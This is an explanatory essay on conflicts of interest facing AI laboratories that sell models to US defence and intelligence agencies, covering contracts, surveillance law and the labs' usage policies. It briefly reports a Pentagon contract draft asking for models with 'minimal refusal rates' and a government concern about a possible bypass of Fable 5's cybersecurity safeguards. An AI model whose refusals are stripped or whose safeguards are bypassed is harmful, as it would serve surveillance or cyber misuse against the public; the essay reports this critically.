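# Conflicts of interest when frontier AI laboratories supply intelligence and defence agencies

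## Which agencies buy frontier models, and on what terms

Frontier laboratories are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The leading American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and all four have held contracts with the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The Pentagon runs the armed forces and several intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications around the world. The laboratories publish rules on how customers may use their models, and some of those rules cover surveillance.

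Companies that try to limit how a state may surveil people also take money from agencies that carry out surveillance. The money may lead a laboratory to loosen those limits, or the sale may give it a say over them that no outsider would get. Judging between these possibilities requires knowing who sells what to whom, under what kind of contract, and what the law already lets the buyer do.

### The July 2025 awards and GenAI.mil

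On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each has a ceiling of $200 million, which is the most the government may spend under it, and actual spending can be far lower. The money was for "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself rather than answering one question at a time. The Pentagon did not specify the missions, as Albon noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025), though it had said it wanted AI for intelligence analysis, campaigning, logistics and data collection. Intelligence analysis and data collection are both closely related to surveillance. The Intercept later sued for records of the four companies' military work, and Biddle (2026) reported on the records it obtained in *AI Giants Work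 Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial models for unclassified work. Google's Gemini was the first model available, and xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT joined on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). ChatGPT was added after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026).

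The Pentagon counted more than 1.3 million users in GenAI.mil's first five months, along with hundreds of thousands of agents that those users had set up. These figures are a better measure of how many people have used the platform than of how much they rely on it. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an unnamed official who complained in September 2026 of being unable to build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to an inbox. The official said that twenty minutes with a private Claude subscription at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. Other staff may have had more success, since the Pentagon was training sailors to build agents that summer.

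### The classified-network agreements of 2026

A classified network is a government computer system for secret information, closed to people without clearance and usually cut off from the public internet. The United States classifies its secrets as confidential, secret or top secret, according to the German broadcaster DW's coverage of the Pentagon's deals. The Pentagon has a separate scale, the Impact Level, for the cloud systems that hold its data. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* describes the upper levels. Impact Level 5, where GenAI.mil operates, covers information that is sensitive but unclassified. Level 6 covers classified data up to secret. Level 7, a semi-official label, covers top secret material and the most sensitive systems.

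Anthropic's Claude was the only frontier model on classified systems until early 2026. xAI reached a deal for classified systems in February, and OpenAI announced its own on 28 February. Google also had one before May, according to a New York Times report carried by the Miami Herald. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies for Levels 6 and 7, and added an eighth within hours. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists all eight: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX is included because it now includes xAI.

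Only three of the eight companies that the Pentagon called "frontier artificial intelligence companies" are frontier laboratories in the usual sense: OpenAI, Google, and xAI under its new owner. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle matter to the Pentagon largely for their computing infrastructure, and NVIDIA is best known for its chips. Reflection, a start-up that NVIDIA backs, had not publicly released a model when Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in July. She asked, among much else, why Reflection had won a place.

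It is also unclear how firm the agreements were when they were announced. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson as saying that some companies were already on contract and others were still settling the details. The Pentagon gave no start dates and did not say how much, if anything, it was paying.

The Pentagon's only published statement on terms of use was that the models were for "lawful operational use". The New York Times described the standard as "any lawful use", now the usual name for a contract term that lets an agency use a model for any legal purpose, with no further limits from the supplier. It is not known whether all eight companies signed the same text. OpenAI has published some of its wording. Warren asked Hegseth for the full text of every agreement, and asked whether the terms differed between companies and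 whether the Pentagon had offered any company narrower terms than it offered Anthropic.

The Pentagon says it signed so many suppliers because it had relied too heavily on one, Anthropic. Emil Michael, the under secretary who runs its research and engineering, called it "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner" and added that this partner had not wanted to work with the military on the military's terms. Anthropic had insisted on contract limits covering mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated it a supply chain risk, which shuts a supplier out of national security systems. The argument for using several suppliers has some force even without this dispute, because the leading model changes every few months. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, told DefenseScoop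 that the expansion was "necessary and, frankly, inevitable". She expected most of the gain to come in paperwork, and wanted users trained against automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily.

### Direct contracts, intermediaries and usage policies

An agency can obtain a model directly from the laboratory or as part of another company's product. Under a direct contract, the laboratory and the agency can negotiate how the agency may use the model. In an indirect sale, the laboratory licenses its model to a company such as Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments. That company builds the model into its own system and sells that system to the agency.

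When CDAO announced the July 2025 awards, it also described offering models to military headquarters through an Army workspace built on software called Ask Sage, and to the wider department through its data platforms. One of those platforms is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies and the military uses for intelligence and targeting. Claude first reached classified networks through Palantir, as part of Maven.

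Buying through Palantir rather than directly can change whether an agency is bound by a laboratory's usage policy, the published rules on what customers may do with its models. The policy binds a customer only if the customer's contract includes it, and a large customer can negotiate exceptions or refuse it outright. In a direct sale, the laboratory and the agency can negotiate these terms directly. An agency that buys through Palantir has signed with Palantir, so the laboratory's rules bind the agency only if Palantir has included them in that contract. If an analyst then breaks a rule, the laboratory's complaint is initially against Palantir.

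A model on a classified network has to run on computers inside that network, and cloud providers such as Microsoft and Amazon Web Services operate them for the government. A laboratory with a direct Pentagon agreement may therefore still depend on another firm's computers to deliver its model.

The legal form of the contract also affects how freely the parties can set its terms. Most US government purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which prescribes standard clauses on competition, audits, ethics and much else. An other transaction agreement is exempt from most of those rules. Congress created this form to attract companies unwilling to accept ordinary procurement, and the Pentagon often uses it for prototypes. The parties negotiate terms that the regulation would otherwise dictate, so a supplier has more room to write limits into the deal and the agency has just as much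 room to keep them out. A successful prototype can lead to a production contract without a new competition. The Pentagon described OpenAI's $200 million award as a prototype agreement of this kind in its contract notice of June 2025, a month before the joint announcement.

Outside the military, federal agencies do much of their buying through the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates prices for them. Its OneGov programme offered Claude at $1 per user. *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic extended the offer to 31 October. A laboratory earns almost nothing from a sale at that price, but it benefits because civil servants get used to the product.

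### Who supplies whom at the end of 2026

The public record is most complete for the armed forces. In September 2026 Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the military's classified work had moved off Anthropic's models, with the Maven work having moved months earlier. The remainder, he said, would follow by the end of the month. By then, Maven users were working with ChatGPT and Grok. Later in September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

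| Supplier | July 2025 award | GenAI.mil (unclassified) | Classified networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to $200 million | Since August 2026 | Deal in February 2026, listed again on 1 May; in use in Maven |
| Google | Up to $200 million | First model on the platform | Deal before May 2026, listed again on 1 May |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | Up to $200 million | Since August 2026 | Deal in February 2026, listed again on 1 May; in use in Maven |
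| Anthropic | Up to $200 million | Not among the models added | First on them, through Palantir; about 90% replaced by September 2026 |
| Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle | None | No model of their own announced | Agreements of 1 May 2026 |
| NVIDIA, Reflection | None | No model of their own announced | Agreements of 1 May 2026 |

Intelligence agencies are harder to classify as buyers, partly because they are not fully separate from the armed forces. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which named intelligence as one of three purposes of the strategy behind the May agreements. A supplier that signs for top secret networks should therefore expect intelligence work, though no public document ties a particular model to a particular NSA programme. While one part of the Pentagon was removing Anthropic's Claude, the NSA was reportedly using Mythos, an Anthropic model not yet released to the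 public and known for cyber operations. Breaking Defense mentioned this in May 2026 as a report by others, so it is weaker evidence than a contract notice. If the report is right, Anthropic still had a commercial interest in intelligence customers after it was excluded from military contracts.

These announcements contain no equivalent of the Pentagon's lists for the Department of Homeland Security, the parent of Immigration and Customs Enforcement. The department can buy models through the GSA, as other civilian agencies can, or receive one inside an intermediary's product, but this availability doesn't prove that its officers use them.

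### What the law lets agencies collect

Under a contract for "any lawful use", the law sets the limits, and US surveillance law is a patchwork. It starts with the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. To search a home or listen to a domestic phone call, the government normally needs a warrant from a judge who has found probable cause. The amendment gives foreigners abroad little protection, and courts have long held that people give up much of its protection for records they hand to a company, such as a bank or a phone carrier. The Supreme Court narrowed that exception for company records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), and police now generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's location history from a phone carrier.

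The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 governs spying inside the United States for foreign intelligence. The government must ordinarily show a special court probable cause that a named target is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, lets the government target foreigners outside the country without a court order for each one. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) describes the process. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write a certification with procedures for choosing targets, handling the information collected and searching it. The court reviews the procedures and can approve them for up to a year. The government then directs communications companies to help collect the targets' messages.

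When an American writes to or calls a foreign target abroad, the agency collects both sides of the exchange, which the agencies call incidental collection. Analysts can later search the stored messages for an American's name or address. Privacy advocates in Congress have wanted for years to require a warrant for these searches. The government defends the programme as useful, saying that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it (Michigan Public 2026, relaying NPR).

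Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026 after Congress failed to renew it. Collection continues because the law lets existing court approvals run their term, and the court had approved a new certification in March. Companies must still obey directives already issued, and the court can hold them in contempt if they refuse. The approval lasts until 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). After that, without a new law, the government would generally have to seek an order for each target. Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew the power before the new Congress sits, while Senator Ron Wyden and others are demanding a warrant rule. Whether renewal would be attached to the annual defence bill was still unsettled on 18 November, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant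 dispute* (2026), on the community news site anoni.net. For an AI supplier, this means that the meaning of "lawful" in a contract can change. Unless the contract specifies the law as of a fixed date, the surveillance it permits in April 2027 may differ from what it permitted at signing.

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, governs most intelligence collection that the 1978 act does not cover, chiefly collection overseas. No court approves this collection in advance. Agencies follow guidelines approved by the Attorney General, and a president can amend the order without Congress. The collection can include Americans' messages, since they cross foreign cables and servers. In June 2026 two Republican committee chairs, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap that Section 702's expiry would leave.

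Agencies can also buy commercially available information, which is personal data sold by brokers, such as location histories from phone apps. *Carpenter* dealt with the government compelling a carrier to hand over records, and agencies have argued that buying data on the open market is different. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Wyden's office in 2021 that it did not read the ruling to require a warrant for such purchases, and Congress has passed no general statute requiring one. Under an "any lawful use" term, an agency that takes this view can run a model on the data it has bought without further permission from the model's supplier.

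How far the Pentagon does so is not public. In a letter to Hegseth, Warren wrote that the Pentagon regularly acquires vast commercial datasets containing Americans' personal data. She asked whether it buys bulk location data and whether it uses, or plans to use, AI to analyse the data it buys. She gave him until 20 July 2026 to reply, in unclassified form as far as possible.

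## What a conflict of interest is, and which ones a supplier has

US law gives agencies wide latitude to collect data and analyse it with models, so a laboratory's own rules may be the only limit on some kinds of surveillance. The laboratories write those rules while selling to the agencies the rules would restrain. Doctors, lawyers and engineers have long argued about similar positions, but the term "conflict of interest" is fairly new. Davis and Johnston, in *Conflict of Interest in Four Professions*, date the first court case to use it in roughly its present sense to 1949, and found no ordinary English dictionary with an entry for it before 1971.

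### Primary and secondary interests

The usual terms for describing conflicts of interest come from the political theorist Dennis Thompson, who was writing about medicine in 1993. Spevick (2003) quotes his definition in *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*. A primary interest is the purpose of a professional's work, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. A secondary interest is something else that might influence the professional's decisions, typically money. A conflict of interest is a set of conditions in which the secondary interest tends to unduly influence judgement about the primary one.

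The secondary interest is not wrong in itself. Doctors have to earn a living, and Thompson (2004), in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine*, allowed that such interests may even be a desirable part of practice. They become objectionable when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision. Thompson's later wording, in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* (2009), is a little more demanding. It requires that people reasonably believe, based on experience of similar cases, that the circumstances create a "substantial risk" of undue influence.

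Also in 2009, the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body on health, published a report on doctors' ties to drug and device companies. In the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, the report's committee used a definition close to Thompson's and stressed that a conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest actually sways anyone, a point that people accused of a conflict tend to resist. The committee argued that outsiders can rarely establish a person's motives, and that an inquiry thorough enough to try would be intrusive. The motives behind an institution's decisions are usually even harder to establish. Finding a conflict is therefore a judgement about a situation, not about the character of whoever is in it. Lawyers take this for granted. According to Davis and Johnston, the legal profession censures a lawyer for taking on a client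 without dealing with a conflict, not for encountering one.

The philosopher Michael Davis starts from a relationship in which one person relies on another's judgement. His example, in *Michael Davis' Commentary on "Taking a Position of Influence"*, is an engineering professor whom a university asks to help award research grants while the professor is applying for one. The professor may favour their own proposal without noticing, or may try so hard to be fair that they go too easy on the rivals. "Even you cannot know whose interest you will in fact serve," Davis writes. By the same reasoning, a defence contract could make a laboratory's surveillance rules too lax, or needlessly strict because the company wants to look independent. In both cases the public has less reason to rely on those rules.

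The law professor Marc Rodwin thinks that Thompson and the Institute of Medicine strayed from the legal meaning of "conflict of interest". In *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine*, he says that a conflict requires an obligation to serve some party or perform some role, together with an incentive or a rival loyalty that encourages a breach of that obligation. He warns that looser definitions end up treating every source of bias as a conflict of interest. His definition is the hardest for critics of the laboratories to satisfy, because they have to identify the obligation.

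### What a conflict of interest is not

Bias is a fault in a decision that someone has already made. If an email showed that a company had rewritten a surveillance rule to win a contract, critics would have evidence of bias itself rather than just a risk of it. Thompson calls that "the victory of the wrong interest" and treats it as a different offence from a conflict of interest. A bribe generally creates "something more serious" than a conflict of interest, according to Davis (quoted in *Conflicts of Interest and Self-Dealing in the Professions*, 2004), though the mere offer of one can create a conflict. Complicity means contributing to someone else's wrongdoing, whereas a conflict of interest can exist even if every use of the model is proper.

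Ordinary commercial self-interest is not a conflict of interest either. A car dealer who praises their own cars has an interest in the sale, but no sensible buyer relies on the dealer for a neutral opinion. A laboratory that sold software and offered no views on surveillance would be in much the same position.

The Institute of Medicine's committee also distinguished conflicts of interest from conflicts of obligation, in which two primary interests compete. Some people at the laboratories face the second kind because they believe both that democracies need capable intelligence services and that citizens need privacy. Choosing between those aims is hard even for someone with nothing to gain. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors authoritarian governments could use AI to build surveillance states, and that it was committed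 to working with free societies to prevent this. If Anthropic sincerely believes this, it has a public-spirited reason to sell to intelligence agencies. The sale also earns money, and an outsider can't tell how much of the decision each motive explains.

### The argument, and where it could fail

The case that a supplier has a conflict of interest over surveillance rests on three premises:

1. Laboratories claim to judge, on the public's behalf, what surveillance is acceptable.
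2. They gain from agencies that want wide permissions.
3. The gain could sway the judgement.

The second premise is the easiest to support. The Pentagon wants to be "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Toh and Ayoub (2026) quote this phrase in *The Business of Military AI*, their study for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University. They also describe the kind of work that wide permissions would cover. Maven, which began in 2017 as a project to pick out people and objects in drone and satellite images, now also draws on mobile-phone locations and social media. Toh and Ayoub think that much of the data the military buys may concern Americans, so a rule against analysing such data in bulk would deprive the agencies of something they value.

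The third premise is only that the gain could have an effect. The Institute of Medicine's committee cited research suggesting that even small gifts may influence doctors without their knowing it. That finding may not apply directly to companies, where several people draft a usage policy and can check one another. But they all work for the same employer, whose sales staff want the contract. According to *Conflicts of Interest and Self-Dealing in the Professions*, the philosopher Michael Bayles argued that professions which regulate themselves have systematic conflicts of interest. Laboratories that write their own surveillance rules are also regulating themselves.

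Executives might reply that revenue never influences their decisions. *Avoiding conflict over conflicts of interest*, by Harsha, summarises Archon Fung and Thompson's answer to public officials who say the same. They call this reply "motive denial" and point out that officials may deceive themselves about their own motives. A better reply would be to ask the public to judge the rules by their content, regardless of who profits. The Institute of Medicine's committee considered the medical version of that request and objected that many people affected by a decision can't assess it, and that those who can may do so only after the damage is done. The objection is stronger for surveillance than for medicine, since people whose messages an agency analyses usually never learn of it.

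The first premise is the most open to doubt. A defender of the laboratories can use Rodwin's definition to argue that a company has no duty to the public to exercise judgement about surveillance. Congress and the courts decide what the state may do, the company decides what to sell, and its directors answer to its shareholders. On this view, the laboratory is like the car dealer, and anyone who sees a conflict of interest misunderstands what companies are for.

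The strength of that defence depends on the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. As such, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. People whose data an agency runs through Claude seem to be among those affected. Anthropic also created a trust of "financially disinterested" members who can elect most of its board. The founders presumably insisted on disinterested trustees because they thought money might distort the board's judgement.

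The duty to balance these interests is weaker in law than it sounds. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, and under Delaware law only stockholders above a minimum holding can sue over the balancing. Directors owe no duty to members of the public because of the balancing requirement, so someone under surveillance could not take Anthropic to court for striking the balance badly.

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, is legally required to act for another person's benefit. Rodwin cautions that writers often use the word as a metaphor, and a court is unlikely to treat humanity as OpenAI's client. Still, by using the word, OpenAI invited people to rely on its judgement. Its business became a public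 benefit corporation in October 2025, controlled by a non-profit foundation.

Google and xAI have promised less. Google's parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary corporation. In 2018 Google pledged not to pursue surveillance technology that violated internationally accepted norms, but it withdrew the pledge in 2025. xAI began as a benefit corporation in Nevada and gave up that status in 2024. As a claim about a role the companies volunteered for, the first premise therefore holds fairly well for Anthropic and OpenAI, and less well for Google and xAI.

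A laboratory could escape the argument that it has a conflict of interest by accepting "any lawful use", publishing no limits of its own and leaving the rules on surveillance to legislators. It would also have to stay out of policymaking, and few suppliers do. Toh and Ayoub describe industry leaders taking a growing part in policy on how the military buys, tests and oversees technology in which they have a financial stake.

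### What a supplier stands to gain

Critics usually begin with contract revenue, which is also the easiest interest to measure. Thompson advises comparing a financial gain with the recipient's normal income. One of the Pentagon's July 2025 awards, with a ceiling of $200 million, would bring in at most $100 million a year if spent evenly over two years. That is 0.2 per cent of OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year), which The Wall Street Journal put at about $50 billion in late November 2026. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports quarterly revenue of $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at the same pace, so an award of this size would add at most about 0.15 per cent. For Alphabet, which took in about $350 billion in 2024, the maximum would be about 0.03 per cent.

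A company seems unlikely to bend an important rule for a fifth of one per cent of its sales, but that figure may understate the incentive. OpenAI and Anthropic were far smaller in July 2025, when the award would have mattered more to them. Defence bodies with intelligence missions may keep their AI spending secret, as Toh and Ayoub note, so the public awards may not be the total. Those awards may also lead to larger contracts. The Army gave Palantir one worth up to $10 billion in 2025, and the Pentagon plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion on the Maven Smart System through 2029. But even a billion dollars a year would be only 2 per cent of OpenAI's present revenue. xAI is a different case because its owner, SpaceX, also launches military satellites and so depends on the Pentagon for much more than model sales.

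Classified work brings access and prestige as well as fees. A supplier learns what intelligence agencies need and can tell banks and allied governments that the Pentagon trusts its security. Officials writing policy are more likely to listen to its executives. Thompson counts recognition and professional advancement among secondary interests, and says that rules concentrate on money because it is easier to quantify, not because it corrupts more.

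A supplier also has an interest in regulatory favour. The federal government decides matters that affect a laboratory's entire business, including which models it may offer to foreigners. A company can see the advantage of a reputation for cooperating even if no official offers anything in return.

### The June 2026 export-control order

A supplier also has reason to fear the same powers. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then disabled both models for everyone, Kahn (2026) reported that night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The department used export controls, which normally govern the transfer of weapons and sensitive technology to other countries. A client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, calls this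 the first known use of export controls in this way.

Anthropic said the government was concerned about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's help with certain cybersecurity tasks. The company called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The government did not publish the order, so Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* relied on Anthropic's description of it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the restrictions by letter on 30 June, ending a standoff that had lasted 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

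Anthropic's third-quarter revenue works out at roughly $185 million a day, so the $200 million award equals little more than one day's sales. At that rate, an order that stopped 6 per cent of sales for 18 days would cost the company as much as the award could bring in. This is not an estimate of what the June order cost, since Anthropic kept selling its other models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with commitments of that size can't easily withstand a long interruption to its sales.

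On its face the order had nothing to do with surveillance, and no public evidence ties it to Anthropic's earlier refusal of the Pentagon's terms. But a conflict of interest requires only circumstances that could influence a decision, and Commerce and the Pentagon answer to the same president, who in February had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic listed both events in its prospectus and warned that similar action could recur, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The warning is good evidence that Anthropic's management has the possibility in mind, but lawyers draft such warnings broadly to protect a company from lawsuits, so it is a poor guide to how likely another order is.

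A laboratory that gave up every defence contract would lose the revenue interest, but it would still have to deal with the Commerce Department over export law. This applies to OpenAI, Google and xAI as well as Anthropic. This part of the conflict comes from the state rather than from the company's desire for sales, and judging by the figures above, it is probably the larger part. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that governments also rely on the companies they regulate for their own operations. That reliance gives a supplier some leverage.

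### Interests that pull the other way

Some of a laboratory's secondary interests favour strict rules. Most of its revenue comes from customers other than the Pentagon, and people who confide in a chatbot may leave if they come to associate it with spying. Skilled researchers are scarce and can work elsewhere. Jacob Coxon's public resignation from Anthropic in September 2026, which Rosenbacke and colleagues recount, showed how much attention one departing employee can draw, though it concerned the race to build more powerful systems rather than surveillance. A reputation for safety also helps sell a product to cautious businesses.

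It is harder to say which way investors' interests push a supplier. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's public-benefit status could lead some investors to value its shares less, particularly if the status became prominent again, as it arguably had in the Pentagon dispute. Anthropic warned that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection. Resisting an agency may therefore please some customers and worry others.

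These pressures may offset the agencies' influence, but they don't make the laboratory impartial. A company that adopts a rule to please its users or a buyer is not judging what serves the public interest. The same rule might even satisfy both users and agencies, if it began with a firm ban on mass surveillance and then defined the term so narrowly that it barely restricted the agencies.

### How severe the conflict is

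The Institute of Medicine's committee judged the severity of a conflict by how likely undue influence is and how serious the resulting harm could be, with three questions for each. The table applies these six questions to two invented but realistic sales: an assistant that drafts memos and summarises meetings for a defence agency, and a tool that searches intercepted messages and purchased location data for an intelligence agency.

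| Question | Office assistant | Intelligence analysis tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Likelihood of influence** | | |
| How valuable is the secondary interest? | Modest fees per user, possibly very many users | Fees may be secret; more prestige and access |
| How long and close is the relationship? | Wide but shallow; the agency can switch models | Close; the supplier's engineers may need clearances |
| How much discretion does the supplier have? | Little, since few tasks raise surveillance questions | A great deal, in defining surveillance and granting exceptions |
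| **Seriousness of harm** | | |
| What primary interest is at risk? | Accurate work and the privacy of staff | The public's freedom from unjustified monitoring |
| How far do the consequences reach? | Mostly the agency's own staff | Possibly millions of people |
| How accountable is the supplier? | Users notice faults and can complain | Secrecy keeps the people affected from checking |

The analysis tool is the more severe case on nearly every question, and money contributes least to the difference. An assistant with a million users might well earn more than a specialised tool for a few hundred analysts, so a rule based only on contract size could flag the wrong sale. The ranking also depends on what each product does today. A general-purpose model that drafts memos can analyse personal records as soon as an agency connects it to them, and the office assistant would then belong in the right-hand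 column.

An activity may be justified despite a severe conflict. Thompson gives the example of a scientist who holds the patent on a promising treatment and may need to help design the clinical trial because nobody else understands the treatment well enough. A laboratory can make a similar case for writing the limits on its own model, because it knows the model's abilities and failures better than any agency does. In medicine, this is allowed on the condition that independent, effective reviewers with no conflict of their own can check the decisions. On a classified network, many of those with the clearance to act as reviewers work for the buyer.

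## How laboratories write limits on surveillance

A laboratory can limit surveillance through its usage policy, exceptions for particular agencies, contract terms, model training, and the laws it asks legislators to pass. These methods differ mainly in how much say the buyer has. A company drafts its usage policy before negotiating with any particular agency, whereas a contract requires the agency's agreement.

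### Policies, contracts and trained refusals

Developers make their usage policies binding through terms of service or licences, according to Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024). An agency with its own contract may have accepted neither. xAI has addressed this for at least some federal customers. Its terms for federal buyers through the reseller Carahsoft include a copy of its usage policy, require the customer to comply with it, and allow "non-material" updates. The attached policy restricts surveillance less than the other three laboratories' policies do.

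Unlike a contract term, a trained refusal takes effect even if the user has never read the contract. The consumer version of ChatGPT declines to rank targets for drone strikes. A large customer can ask for a version that declines less often, and the Pentagon seems to have done so. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document, released under a freedom-of-information lawsuit, that required OpenAI to test and refine "Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates".

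OpenAI's spokesperson said that the document was a draft, that OpenAI had rejected the wording and that the signed contract does not contain it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. The Pentagon later said the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. Even on OpenAI's account, the draft is direct evidence of what the buyer wanted, and an example of a supplier refusing. The contract update of 27 February 2026 has the same heading on Mission Models, but the government redacted everything beneath it, so outsiders can't see what replaced the phrase.

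Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably meant few or no safeguards. She was also troubled that private companies decide such matters in war at all, an objection that applies equally to a model that refuses often.

### The four usage policies compared

Three of the four policies date from 2026. The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. xAI's policy, in force since August, now carries the name SpaceXSI (2026). Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is the oldest and applies to the Google products that refer to it.

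| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI (SpaceXSI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of text | 12 November 2026 | 20 November 2026 | 17 December 2024 | 14 August 2026 |
| Tracking people | Bans tracking people without consent by location, communications, associations and other means | Bans monitoring or profiling people's private or sensitive information without authorisation | Bans tracking or monitoring people without consent | No general clause; bans stalking, espionage and violations of privacy |
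| Data already collected | Names it explicitly | Bans aggregating private information without authorisation | No mention | No mention |
| Biometrics | Bans facial recognition for tracking, and inferring traits such as race or politics from biometrics | Bans face databases without consent and real-time remote identification in public | Bans use without legally required consent | No specific clause |
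| Police and intelligence work | Bans making or suggesting criminal justice decisions, and monitoring in investigations | Requires OpenAI's review and approval | No specific clause | No specific clause |
| Exceptions | Contracts tailored to certain government customers | Case by case, for one partner and one use | Where substantial public benefits outweigh the harms | None for governments |

Anthropic's text is the most specific. It forbids tracking a person "through analysis of previously collected data", as an agency does when it searches records it has bought. It also forbids building or improving tools for the surveillance it prohibits. Google's single line on tracking could cover the same conduct, but a customer could argue that "tracks or monitors" refers only to following someone in real time.

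These limits depend largely on consent. Anthropic's policy permits tracking that individuals have agreed to, such as by a consumer app where the user has opted in. Someone who taps "allow" when a weather app asks for their location has agreed to some use of it, and data brokers often rely on that agreement. The policy can naturally be read as limiting consent to the app's own purpose, but it doesn't say so explicitly.

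xAI lists its bans on espionage, stalking and privacy violations under the instruction to comply with the law. Read literally, the ban on espionage would shut out its intelligence customers, so the company presumably means illegal spying. For an agency that already considers its work lawful, the policy adds very little.

OpenAI's 2025 rules required its review and approval for national security and intelligence uses, and the 2026 version added law enforcement. For approved uses, its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, published in July 2026, prohibit mass domestic surveillance, which OpenAI describes as including "unauthorized or unconstrained collection, analysis, or monitoring". They also prohibit using its models to retaliate against people for lawfully exercising their rights. OpenAI expects individual decisions to build up into a kind of "case law", but it promises to share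 what it learns with the company, not with the public.

### Anthropic's exceptions for governments

Anthropic's policy is strict enough to rule out most intelligence work, but the company doesn't apply it in full to every customer. The policy lets Anthropic sign contracts that tailor the restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if the company judges the contract and its safeguards adequate to limit the harms.

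Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, as it stood in December 2025, gives one example. Carefully selected government bodies may use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis in accordance with the law. The bans on domestic surveillance, censorship, weapons design, disinformation and malicious cyber operations stay in place. When deciding whether to make an exception, the company considers:

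- whether the model suits the proposed use
- the agency's legal authorities
- the agency's willingness to stay in dialogue with Anthropic
- safeguards against misuse and mistakes
- how much independent and democratic oversight the agency and its use of AI are under

The last criterion requires the kind of outside check that medical ethicists want when they allow an expert with a conflict of interest to take part. But Anthropic itself decides whether the oversight is good enough, and it earns money when it decides that it is. OpenAI also makes its own approval decisions and earns money when it approves.

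Foreign and domestic surveillance can also be hard to separate. Because of incidental collection, an analyst who asks Claude to summarise the contacts of a Section 702 target may be doing foreign intelligence analysis and reading Americans' messages at the same time. The exceptions page doesn't specify when such work becomes domestic surveillance.

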